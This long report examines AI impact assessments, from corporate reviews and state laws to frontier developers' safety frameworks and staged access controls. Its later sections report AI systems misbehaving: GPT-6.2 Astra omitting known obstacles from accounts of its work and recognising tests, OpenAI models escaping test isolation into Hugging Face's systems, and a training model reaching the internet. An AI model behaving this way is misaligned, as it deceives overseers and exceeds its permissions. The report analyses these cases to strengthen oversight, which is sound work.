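The hospital team reports every use on its list. This test is broader than the US government's high-impact category because it applies whether or not the output is a principal basis for a decision. It also covers the insurer. Otherwise, a patient's unpaid hospital bill might get only one line under "unsupported uses", because teams fill in the detailed table of stakeholders and harms only for intended uses. However, the team decides whether a trigger applies, and the office that reviews the case belongs to the same company.

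### The standard behind the form

In March 2026 Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still offered the 2022 template. By that summer the company had rewritten the standard behind it, with contributions from more than 80 employees, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The template that outsiders can read therefore belongs to the earlier standard. Some requirements now apply to every system, and others only in particular scenarios, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft also wrote its first chapter of rules for using other developers' AI applications. Under these rules, teams must assess how people will use the application in practice, and record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead.

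The volume of reviews helps explain the rewrite. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about ten every working day. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, almost a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. Over 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar tools, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) argues that organisations must monitor and test such systems while they run as well as before deployment.

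These figures measure the reviewers' workload but not its effect, since a review that approves everything counts the same as one that stops a dangerous product. The report's case studies are more informative because they describe what teams changed.

### Assessments that changed a product

Copilot Health, Microsoft's service for medical questions, went through a Sensitive Use review. One concern was that people leave out important details. Someone might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, and the two together could point to a blood clot. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. The first release went only to selected adults in the United States, because the team had done its user research with that group.

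Microsoft changed its image generator MAI-Image-1 late in testing, after a child safety review found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user hadn't asked for. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. In both cases the assessor identified a specific problem, and the team made a change that an outsider can evaluate. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and a company is unlikely to choose one in which managers ignored the reviewers.

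In an earlier case, in 2019, Google hired an outside consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), to examine the human rights risks of its celebrity recognition tool before release. BSR had previously assessed Facebook's effects in Myanmar. The tool identifies famous people in video, so that a broadcaster can search its archive for an actor. A customer who could add photographs of anyone could also use it to search for a protester or a former partner. After the assessment, Google offered the tool only to approved media and entertainment companies, limited it to a defined set of celebrities and let those people opt out. Google said the assessment had shaped both the tool's design and the rules for its use.

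The timing was better than in Myanmar, and BSR published a summary, so outsiders can compare the risks with the restrictions. They can't tell exactly how much BSR contributed, because Google might have restricted the tool anyway. It had announced in 2018 that it wouldn't yet sell general-purpose facial recognition.

### What stopped teams at a streaming company

Individual successes don't show what happens when a company assesses dozens of systems. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) studied 107 assessments and interviewed eight employees at an audio-streaming platform operating in more than 180 countries. They don't name the company, though two of them wrote about algorithmic impact assessments on Spotify's engineering blog in 2022.

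The company introduced central requirements for its algorithms in 2021. Teams answered more than two dozen questions about each system with help from a trained representative, who reviewed the answers and turned the problems into a plan of work. The researchers looked for common themes in the answers on risks, obstacles and requests for help. They also interviewed engineers, product leaders and the representatives.

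Teams found harms that a general checklist could easily miss. One program compiled an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks, which shut out newcomers. Systems that favoured popular music could keep less popular musicians from earning a living. Fraud detection could cut off genuine subscribers, and listeners in new markets could get worse recommendations because the company had less data about them. These harms are milder than losing a child or a visa, but they can still deprive musicians of income.

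Finding a problem was often easier than deciding what to do about it. Teams lacked agreed measures of fairness and thresholds for action. If listeners in one country skip 30% of recommended songs and listeners in another skip 36%, the team has to decide whether biased data caused the gap, whether tastes simply differ, and how large a gap would justify rebuilding the model. Filling in a form about "unequal outcomes" doesn't settle any of these questions. Employees asked for worked examples, acceptable thresholds and automatic alerts when a system crossed one.

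The company's structure made this harder. Some teams had inherited old programs after reorganisations and didn't fully understand them. Systems also fed into one another, so the team at the end of a chain might see a problem caused by a program it didn't control. It often couldn't persuade the other team to prioritise the repair. Assessing each system separately can miss such problems, because each team may reasonably say that its own part works. It would help to assess the whole path from the raw data to the song a listener hears, and to put one manager in charge of it.

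Time was the other main obstacle. Teams wanted to investigate further but had too few engineers to run the tests, and the work competed with other product plans. The work became easier to prioritise once the company made it a goal for the whole organisation. Selbst predicted that companies would put business interests first. This can happen even when employees care about a harm, because they may postpone the repair if their managers reward them for launching features. Ashar and colleagues therefore recommend making this work part of employees' goals and performance reviews.

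The assessments led to projects that improved search and recommendations, reduced the use of unnecessary data and added safety mechanisms. But the researchers don't report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or how many teams reported each obstacle. Product teams had picked the systems as high priority, so less prominent ones may have received less attention. Artists and listeners didn't take part, and the researchers list involving them as future work.

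### Would a better form help?

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, tried to improve the assessment report itself. The researchers, from Nokia Bell Labs, drafted a template that combined requirements from the EU's AI Act, the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk and an international standard, ISO 42001. They revised it in half-hour sessions with six compliance experts and 14 people who worked on AI, and stopped at the fifth version, when the sessions no longer produced significant new suggestions.

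They then used it to write a report on an app meant to improve meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared this report with one that followed the usual structure of older assessments. The participants found the new report more complete and broader in the effects it covered, and rated both reports as highly adaptable to different roles and uses of AI. They also said they would use the template while designing a system, not only to show compliance before launch.

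This is evidence that people preferred the document, which matters because staff will avoid a form they find confusing. It doesn't show whether the form helps them find more harms. To test that, researchers could give several teams the same system with known flaws, assign them different forms, and count how many flaws each form helped them find. The template also wouldn't have solved most of the streaming company's problems, because a team with no engineers to spare can describe a harm more clearly and still not fix it.

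Both studies predate the spread of AI agents, so neither contains much about systems that plan and act on their own. Microsoft's later changes address some of the complaints in the studies. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software sends them only the requirements that fit their product. Microsoft also runs many tests centrally, which should help teams that can't build their own.

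### Faster reviews at Meta

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. These reviews covered changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that might affect privacy, harm minors or spread dangerous content. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launch.

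Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues, but NPR reported that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be true if most changes in those areas are minor, but the software would then have to separate minor changes from serious ones reliably.

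Suppose a company reviews 1,000 changes, 50 of them dangerous. Software clears 900 and sends 100 to human reviewers, including 45 of the dangerous ones. The other five dangerous changes launch without human review. If the company keeps all its reviewers, they can give each remaining case ten times as much attention as before, and may well catch problems in the 45 that they would have missed before. If it dismisses nine in ten reviewers, the five still launch and the remaining cases get no more attention than before. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because it had automated more of the work. The report doesn't establish that the remaining reviews got worse, but at least some of the labour saved evidently didn't go into closer scrutiny.

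### Assessments written by AI

A language model can also write the assessment, quickly turning a product description into a table of stakeholders, harms and mitigations. This could help teams that don't know where to begin, a common difficulty according to Bogucka and colleagues. The model could also suggest groups that a small team of engineers hadn't considered.

An AI-written assessment looks finished whether or not anybody has thought about the product. If one employee generated the text and another signed it, teams would also lose the kind of discussion that Dutch officials valued. Microsoft reports research that links using AI for office work with less critical thinking, as perceived by the workers themselves. Its researchers also found serious weaknesses in the common practice of using one AI system to judge another's outputs. A fluent draft makes it easier to forget the warning in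 Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a newer document on its GitHub site for software projects, that an assessment "cannot certify or attest to the complete safety or fairness" of a system.

AI may be more useful for investigating a system than for writing the assessment. At the streaming company, teams struggled with old code that nobody understood and tests that nobody had time to run. Coding agents can now do much of that work. An agent could trace which programs feed a recommendation, test the result for different groups and give the team its evidence. A named person should still decide whether the harm is acceptable, because a regulator can't hold software accountable for the decision. Before a company relies on automated reviews, it should also test them on past launches that later caused trouble, to see how many they would have stopped.

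### Colorado repeals its assessment duty

Assessments like Microsoft's are voluntary unless a law requires them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required them for AI that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, including those about jobs, loans and housing. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. A tool that summarised job applications could therefore have qualified, even if a human made the decision.

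Deployers would have had to assess each system every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would have covered the system's purpose, its data, the risk of discrimination and the measures against it. If a system kept learning after launch, the resulting changes wouldn't have counted as modifications as long as the deployer had planned for them in its initial assessment and the technical documentation described them. This exception would have spared companies repeated assessments and given them a reason to plan for changes early.

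The duty never took effect. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and a federal lawsuit then challenged the law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

Colorado's new act removes the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It repeals the 2024 provisions and reenacts them with new requirements, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

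Several pressures led to the repeal. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes that businesses had criticised the impact assessments and the wider duty to manage risk. Goodwin also points to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and to the EU's delay of its own rules. The lawsuit added urgency, though the criticism had begun long before it. A bipartisan committee of Colorado legislators recommended the changes. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new law, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

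The new law gives rights to individuals instead. When automated technology materially influences an important decision, companies must disclose its use, explain bad outcomes, let people correct their data and provide meaningful human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law also covers some federally regulated companies that the 2024 law had conditionally exempted. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

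These rights would help someone whom a lender rejected because of a mistake in their file, but they are much less useful against a pattern of refusals. If a model turns down most applicants from one district, each may get an accurate explanation about income or debts, but none can see the other refusals. The company no longer has to do the assessment that would have looked for such a pattern, though the rejected applicants would never have seen that assessment. Colorado could have kept both the rights and the assessment, since explaining a single decision serves a different purpose from examining thousands.

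### California keeps risk assessments

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules on risk assessments that took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses that the state's consumer privacy law already covers. Those are mainly companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, companies that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 people or households, and companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

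Such a business must do an assessment if it sells or shares personal information or processes sensitive information, with some exceptions for ordinary personnel matters. It must also do one if it uses automated technology for a significant decision about lending, housing, education, work or health care. The rules also cover some monitoring of workers, students and job applicants, and the use of personal data to train certain decision or recognition systems. A company that sells a list of customers may therefore need an assessment even if it uses no AI.

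For decisions, though, the rule is narrower than Colorado's 2024 law because it covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A manager who understands a tool's output, considers other information and has the authority to overrule it can keep the tool out of this category. US federal agencies disagree about what counts as genuine human review, and companies will have the same incentive as agencies to define it loosely.

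The assessment has to describe:

- the specific purpose, since "to improve our services" isn't enough
- the personal information involved, and how the company collects, uses and keeps it
- the benefits, and the harm to consumers' privacy, which can include discrimination and economic loss
- the safeguards
- whether the company will go ahead, and who reviewed and approved the decision

For automated decisions, the company also has to describe the system's logic, its limits and how staff will use the output. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. An earlier draft would have banned such processing. Under the final version, the company weighs the risks and benefits itself, so its conclusion matters more than the regulator's unless the agency investigates.

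A business must assess a new activity before starting it. It has until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026 and are still under way. It must review each assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change. The first filings are due on 1 April 2028, so there is no record yet by which to judge the rules.

Companies don't file the assessments themselves. They report how many they did, the period, and the types of activity and personal information involved. An executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the company did the work. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full documents, and the company then has 30 days to supply them. (California has a separate law on safety tests by developers of the most powerful AI models.)

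| Scheme | Who sees the assessment? | Who outside the company can act? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's internal review | The team and its reviewers; the Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses | Nobody, unless a law gives them the power |
| Colorado's 2024 law, now repealed | The company; the attorney general on request | The attorney general |
| Colorado's law from 2027 | There is no assessment; the person affected gets a notice and, after a bad outcome, an explanation | The person affected, by seeking a correction or human review; the attorney general |
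| California's rules | The company; the agency or attorney general on request | The agency or attorney general |

The California filing contains little information, but the agency can use it to decide which companies to question. A lender that advertises instant automated decisions but reports no assessments is an obvious place to start. The number of assessments doesn't show whether they were any good, so the system depends on how often officials ask for the full documents. If companies expect a request once in 20 years, they will write assessments just to have them on file.

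### Should companies have to show their assessments?

Companies object to the cost of assessments and to the risks of disclosing them. The cost is often modest. The streaming company's 107 assessments would have taken 4,280 hours at 40 hours of discussion each, the upper figure from the Dutch trials. That is about a year's work for two and a half people. Tests and repairs cost much more, but a company that skips them leaves other people to bear the harm. Cost is a stronger objection for a small business that buys one tool and can't inspect it. A vendor could do the technical part once for all its customers, and each customer could then assess how it uses the tool.

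Trade secrets are a reason to withhold some details. A competitor might learn a lot from a model's design or training data, and a fraudster could use a list of the signals that trigger a check. But a company can describe who could suffer harm and what it did about it without including either. Microsoft told the public about the calf pain and the trampoline without revealing how its models work. Since January 2026, it has also published 20 documents that explain the limits and safeguards of particular applications and platforms.

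The hardest objection to these assessments is that they can be used against the companies that write them. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, and an employee who writes "this model rejects too many women" may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. Lawyers will then want to soften the sentence or keep the whole document confidential. A company that never assessed its model has no such document to hand over, so the company that did may be worse off in court. Colorado's 2024 law addressed part of this problem by exempting assessments from public-records requests and letting companies give them to the attorney general without losing any legal confidentiality they already had.

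Keeping assessments entirely secret goes too far the other way. Data & Society warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics", because people who suffer harm then have little means to contest it. An assessment that only the company reads can still improve a product, as the streaming study shows. But if managers ignore it, nobody outside the company can find out, and the employee who raised the problem may have no one else to tell.

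A reasonable compromise is for companies to publish a short summary and give the regulator the full assessment. The summary would name the groups at risk, the main harms, the tests and the decision, and leave out code and security details. A legislature could also protect companies from penalties based only on a harm they had recorded, provided they fixed it within a set time. The protection should end if a company recorded a harm, launched anyway and did nothing about it, because an injured person most needs the document in that case.

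## Frontier AI developers' assessments before release

Microsoft's imaginary hospital team could begin by listing its program's intended uses. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do this for a new general-purpose model, because customers will use it for thousands of tasks, many of which nobody at the company has thought of. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and they start their assessments with the worst outcomes. They consider the most dangerous things that someone could do with the model, or that it could do without instructions, and test whether it has the necessary abilities.

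A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. With each major release, the developer publishes a system card, a long report on the tests, the results and the safeguards.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches Critical for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026 Astra became the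 first OpenAI model to reach that level.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had formally requested delays to models twice. Many of the bodies in earlier sections have done less, but the public learned of these requests only through a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

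Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). For biological and chemical weapons, it distinguishes a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon (CB-1) from one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

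Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted individuals and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has fewer limits. Anthropic accepted that Fable's filters would block some harmless work in order to get a wider margin of safety. It kept this arrangement in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The arrangement brings the assessment a little closer to an AIA, because the safeguards depend on who will use the model.

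When developers set a threshold, they are also predicting which abilities will matter, and those predictions can quickly become outdated. OpenAI wrote most of its original framework in December 2023. By August 2026, the company considered it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

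OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the models' dangerous abilities, the safeguards against them and the models' behaviour. The table shows the main results for Astra, most of them taken from a blogger's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| What OpenAI tested | What it found | What it did |
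|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Critical | Applied its strongest safeguards so far |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | High | Applied its strongest safeguards so far |
| Ability to speed up AI research ("self-improvement") | High, a first for a model OpenAI has released | Increased monitoring and checked the model's behaviour |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's restrictions | Worse in some respects | Changed which high-risk requests the model refuses |
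| Honest reports on its own work | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles | Added instructions in Codex, its coding agent |

The last row concerns obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the added instructions make such omissions much rarer in Codex. A business that builds its own tool on the model may have to write similar instructions.

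None of these results stopped the release. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model that reaches a threshold if the company adds safeguards and judges them to be enough. This gives OpenAI considerable room to decide when it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk, whereas a Canadian department whose system scores 51% can't argue about which duties apply.

Testing by SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, improved OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access to the model on 26 October, 22 days before the release, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

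The model showed extensive knowledge of biology, scoring about 61% on a virology test where the human expert baseline is about 22%. That was only about three points above GPT-6 Astra, however, and the model did worse than its predecessor on two other tests. SecureBio found no distinct jump in dangerous ability.

Its most important finding was that an early version of the model, tested without filters, rarely refused to help evade the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also puts separate filters around it. With the filters removed, the early version refused 2.1% of SecureBio's requests, whereas earlier models at the same stage had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full filters had refused them all from the start, but the model's own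 refusals still matter because OpenAI can turn filters off for trusted customers.

In this case an outsider found a specific fault, the company fixed it before launch, and both the fault and the fix are public. But the 100% figure comes from repeating the same test, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle other dangerous requests. The schedule was also tight. If SecureBio had found a new problem in its final week, OpenAI would have had to fix it within four days or postpone the launch.

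Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High for self-improvement, but doubts that the added precautions would be enough "if it mattered most". He also thinks unchanged scores on most behaviour tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tasks are getting harder. That seems right if customers give the new model longer and more important jobs, since the same rate of mistakes will do more damage.

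GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it but differently in ordinary use, so good results on behaviour tests are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

### From test results to safety cases

Tests can show that a model needs safeguards, but someone must also explain why the chosen safeguards are enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of ability brings behaviour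 that is hard to predict.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already has much of this form. One chapter is about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. It builds up the argument claim by claim:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
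- Even if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

A critic can dispute one of these claims without refuting the whole report. The third is the most interesting because it is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it, which Anthropic rates only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Those four claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received and tests of their behaviour.

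Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous model in five. Together they will miss only one in 25 if their failures are unrelated, but still one in five if the same flaw causes both to fail. Anthropic's four reasons presumably overlap somewhat, and the conclusion depends on how much. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own AI, which may well catch errors of logic but is hardly independent.

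In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the new rating.

### What the thresholds leave out

Suppose a benefits office uses GPT-6.2 Astra to summarise 20,000 claims a year, and the summaries omit an important medical condition in 1 in 100 cases. About 200 people may lose money they are entitled to, and tests of the model's hacking ability or weapons knowledge would not reveal the problem. If the omissions mostly affect claimants who struggle to write in the official language, the office will repeatedly wrong the same group.

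| Question | OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra | An AIA of the claim summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | OpenAI, with outside testers | The benefits office |
| When? | Before staff use and again before release | Before the office uses the tool on real claims |
| What counts as an impact? | Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour in tests | Effects on claimants, such as a wrongly refused benefit |
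| Who sees the result? | Everyone can read the system card | The office, and others if the law requires it |
| Who can stop the system? | OpenAI's management and the board's safety committee | The office, or an outside body if the law provides one |

System cards cover some everyday matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses users under 18, health questions, false statements and other topics before its chapter on the framework's dangerous abilities, which starts on page 71. Anthropic tests for bias and for effects on users' wellbeing. But many of these tests concern the person who talks to the model, not a claimant whose file goes through the office's software.

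Developers have good reasons to assess a model's abilities first. A model that can help build a weapon could do so for any customer, so a list of intended uses wouldn't reveal the danger. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the worst harms may be irreversible. Developers also know little about the people a customer will use the model on, which is why Article 27 gives the fundamental rights assessment to deployers.

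People who favour AIAs can answer that the scandals so far have come mostly from software with no dangerous abilities. The Dutch childcare algorithm contributed to thousands of false accusations, though it couldn't have helped anyone build a weapon. A threshold meant for catastrophes won't be triggered when one office wrongly withdraws 200 benefits, even if hundreds of offices make the same mistake.

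Both kinds of assessment are therefore needed, and the most likely failure is that the developer and the office each assume the other has done the work. An office may read that a model has the company's "strongest safeguards yet" and conclude that it is safe to use on claims. Developers could help by publishing error rates for common tasks such as summaries, broken down by language and document length. The finding about omitted obstacles already helps in this way, because an office that knows about it can remove a page from some test files and check whether the summaries mention that it is missing.

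### Assessment before staff use

Canada requires an assessment before a system goes into production. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent to that point was long the public release, which can be too late. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so a review before release would not have covered it.

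OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes what the company has changed. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages and must review both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
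|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Training in safe behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Training in safe behaviour, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI gives several reasons for strict rules at the research stage. The models haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one. Researchers also run them on a larger scale than most customers would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

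Letting staff use a new model is a big step because the model, which until then could reach nothing important, can now access the systems the company runs on. Before staff use the model, OpenAI tests whether it stays within security limits and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor, partly by replaying records of real work. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outsiders for its most capable models and reviews again any warnings from staff use.

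Developers can trial a model by letting staff use it before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff access to a model built for long tasks. This use revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Amsterdam also learned more from a limited trial than from its earlier reviews. OpenAI's approach is fairer in one respect, because the first people exposed to the model's mistakes are its own staff, but others can still get hurt if the model acts outside OpenAI's systems.

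OpenAI also has to be able to stop a model during research. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time staff take to decide to give it.

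Earlier assessment matters more if the best models are never released to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the debate in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

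A company that keeps a model to itself prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the model still works on the company's code and systems. Anthropic argues in its risk report that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. Yet companies usually publish system cards when they release a model. Unless they also report on internal models, outsiders will know least about the setting that Anthropic considers more dangerous. Anthropic has made a start with its risk reports, in which it discusses how far they cover unreleased models.

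### Who checks the developers

OpenAI has begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They examine model behaviour, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and when they may publish. This could solve much of the access problem that hampered auditors of facial recognition, but the access is voluntary and OpenAI could presumably end it.

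Governments have started to add mandatory duties for developers. The European code of practice is formally voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act's binding rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The details on California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details on audits in Illinois come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

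| Rule | When it applies | What large developers must do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published in 2025; enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026 | Write a safety framework and report on each covered model | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | State officials |
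| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The state, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditors |

The AI Office has the strongest powers in the table. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. None of the state duties listed requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

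OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company plans to comply with the European code and the Californian law. It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). Catastrophes are again the main concern, so none of this would cover a wrongly refused benefit. The framework applies mostly to released models, but sometimes also to internal ones if they might evade human oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists what triggers a reassessment, including a material change in a model's abilities and new integrations that raise the risk.

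The legal rules depend partly on how much computing power was used to train a model, whereas OpenAI's older framework doesn't. Computing power is easy to measure before anyone tests the model, but it is a poor proxy for danger because a company that finds a more efficient way to train could produce the same dangerous abilities while staying below the legal threshold.

The Illinois audits will be the first that a US state requires of frontier developers. Their value will depend on the standard the auditors use. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily, and a company that finds a rule inconvenient can rewrite it before the audit. Metcalf and colleagues' warning about organisations that define their own compliance applies here.

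### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of a later system card, the other main changes are that Anthropic now puts less weight on whether a model reaches set thresholds and more on overall risk, and that it publishes regular risk reports.

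Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company wouldn't make the world safer if the others kept developing AI. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence and ability to study the most advanced models.

Critics cited the decision again in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the critics accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving fast, because a company then has the strongest reason to continue. Critics think Anthropic needed its promise because of this pressure, which is also close to the reason the company removed it.

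Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for misuse. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker filters, a criminal can use that model instead, and Anthropic's pause prevents little. The argument is much weaker for a model that its own developer can't control. The research model that got into Hugging Face's systems belonged to OpenAI, which could have prevented that harm by stopping its own test, whatever its competitors were doing.

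Companies also pause training without having promised to. In August 2026 OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, and it paused again in September. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". These decisions deserve credit, but outsiders can't predict the next pause or notice if it doesn't happen. Even without a general promise to pause, a developer could state publicly before each large training run which test results would make it stop. The auditors in Illinois could then check whether the developer did what it said.

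## Assessing AI agents before they act

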